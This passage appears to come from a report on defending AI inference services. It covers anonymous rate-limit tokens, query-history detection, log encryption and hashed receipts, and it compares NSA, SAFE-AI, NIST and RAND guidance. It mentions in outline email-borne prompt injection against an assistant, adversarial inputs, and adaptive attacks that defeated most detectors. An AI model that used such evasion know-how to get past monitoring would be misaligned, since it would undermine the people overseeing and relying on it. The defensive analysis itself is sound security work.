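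Such credentials let a service limit queries without identifying the user. If an issuer gives each account 200 tokens a day and the service accepts each token once, OWASP's example attack of 10,000 queries takes 50 days from one account. However, the service cannot tell that those queries come from one person, and if it recognises an attack, it cannot identify the account to close.

Blacklight works without identifying who sent a query, but it must keep a record of earlier queries, so it cannot run on a service that deletes everything after each answer. An enclave could store encrypted summaries of recent queries that only the processor can decrypt. Customers would then have to accept that data derived from their requests stays on the server, and the operator would have to explain this in the code it opens to inspection.

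How much a history of requests matters depends on the service. A moderation service needs one because its customers' users gain from fooling it. A personal assistant's owner has less reason to attack it, but a stranger might inject instructions through an email. If the servers keep no record, the owner may be the only person who can notice the injection, and investigators will have little to examine afterwards.

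### Logs as a second target

Most operators keep records, and the NSA and its partners advise them to log inputs, outputs, intermediate states and errors, and to watch for frequent or repetitive inputs. If 10,000 employees each ask a company's assistant 20 questions a day, a month of logs holds six million questions. TLS protects each question only in transit, so an intruder who reaches the logs may be able to read them all.

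The agencies also recommend encrypting the logs and storing the keys in a hardware security module, a device designed to use keys without releasing them. This helps if someone steals a disk or a backup, but it does not stop an intruder with an auditor's account, because the system decrypts the logs for that account.

An operator can reduce the danger by storing less data. OWASP describes a signed receipt that contains a hash of the input, the output and details such as the model version, with a timestamp from an independent authority. If a customer later produces the original picture, the operator can check whether it was the one the service received. The receipt has to cover the input and the model version because the same prompt can produce different outputs.

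A receipt that records inputs as hashes is much less useful for recognising an attack in progress. Changing one colour value in a picture produces an ordinary hash that looks unrelated, so the hashes don't show that a series of pictures is nearly identical. Hashes also hide short inputs poorly. If the input is a four-digit number, anyone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and find the match, unless the hash includes a secret.

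Tamper-resistant logs can conflict with customers' requests to delete their data. The NSA and its partners recommend keeping backups of log data that nobody can alter. An operator can reconcile the two by encrypting each customer's records with a separate key and destroying that key on request. The backup then stays unchanged, but nobody can read that customer's records.

### What official guidance assigns to each layer

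MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. It draws on observed attacks and demonstrations by researchers, so it is better evidence that attacks work than that defences do. In *SAFE-AI*, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) match these techniques to security controls from NIST's general catalogue. For insecure APIs, they call encryption, input validation, authentication and authorisation essential. They also warn that authorised users may abuse their access, which is what customers do when they submit adversarial examples.

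The controls listed for that threat don't quite match the text. They omit NIST's controls for input validation and for protecting data in transit, although both are listed under data poisoning. An organisation that worked only from the control codes could miss two measures the text calls essential.

NIST is developing overlays that adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI. In an outline for predictive models, NIST (2026) extends least privilege to AI agents and suggests separate identities for inference services. It lists input validation only as a possible addition, perhaps because it assumes organisations already apply its standard controls for moderate-risk systems.

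The outline is too optimistic in places. It says automated monitoring will identify evasion attempts, but the adaptive attacks described earlier defeated most detectors. It also proposes checking inputs for system commands, as one would for SQL injection. That may catch attacks on the surrounding software, but it would not catch an altered picture, which contains no command.

RAND, a US research organisation, makes similar claims in its tables of recommended controls. The tables list input validation as a way to reduce both prompt injection and input manipulation, and encryption in transit as a protection against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. TLS stops only eavesdroppers, because an attacker who is a customer receives the answers decrypted. The tables list rate limits only as a way to prevent overuse, whereas OWASP also recommends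 them against evasion and model extraction.

| Guidance | Input validation | Encryption | Access control | Support for the assignments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partners, 2024 | Reduces malicious inputs, including prompt injection | Protects traffic, stored models and logs | Roles or, preferably, attributes; stricter login for administrators | 19 cited works, mostly other guidance; no effectiveness figures |
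| SAFE-AI, 2025 | Essential for secure APIs | Essential for secure APIs | Essential, but authorised users may abuse it | Attack techniques from ATLAS; names the remaining risk |
| NIST outline, 2026 | Possible addition | Possible addition for stored data | Least privilege for people and programs | Links to attacks in NIST's taxonomy; no effectiveness figures |
| RAND tables | Reduces prompt injection and input manipulation | Reduces interception and model inversion | Reduces unauthorised use and model theft | A short explanation for each control |

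Some of this advice needs little quantitative evidence. For example, requiring a login on a server that lets strangers delete its models is justified without a controlled trial. Claims about manipulated inputs need evidence much more, because published tests often contradict them.

The NIST overlays are also unfinished, and NIST describes them as a starting point that organisations need not use. NIST had planned a public draft of the predictive-model overlay by mid-2026. However, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), which received that name in October 2026, still lists nothing newer than the January outline.

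In addition to the three layers, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. By that standard, an assistant with access to its owner's entire mailbox would be too risky.
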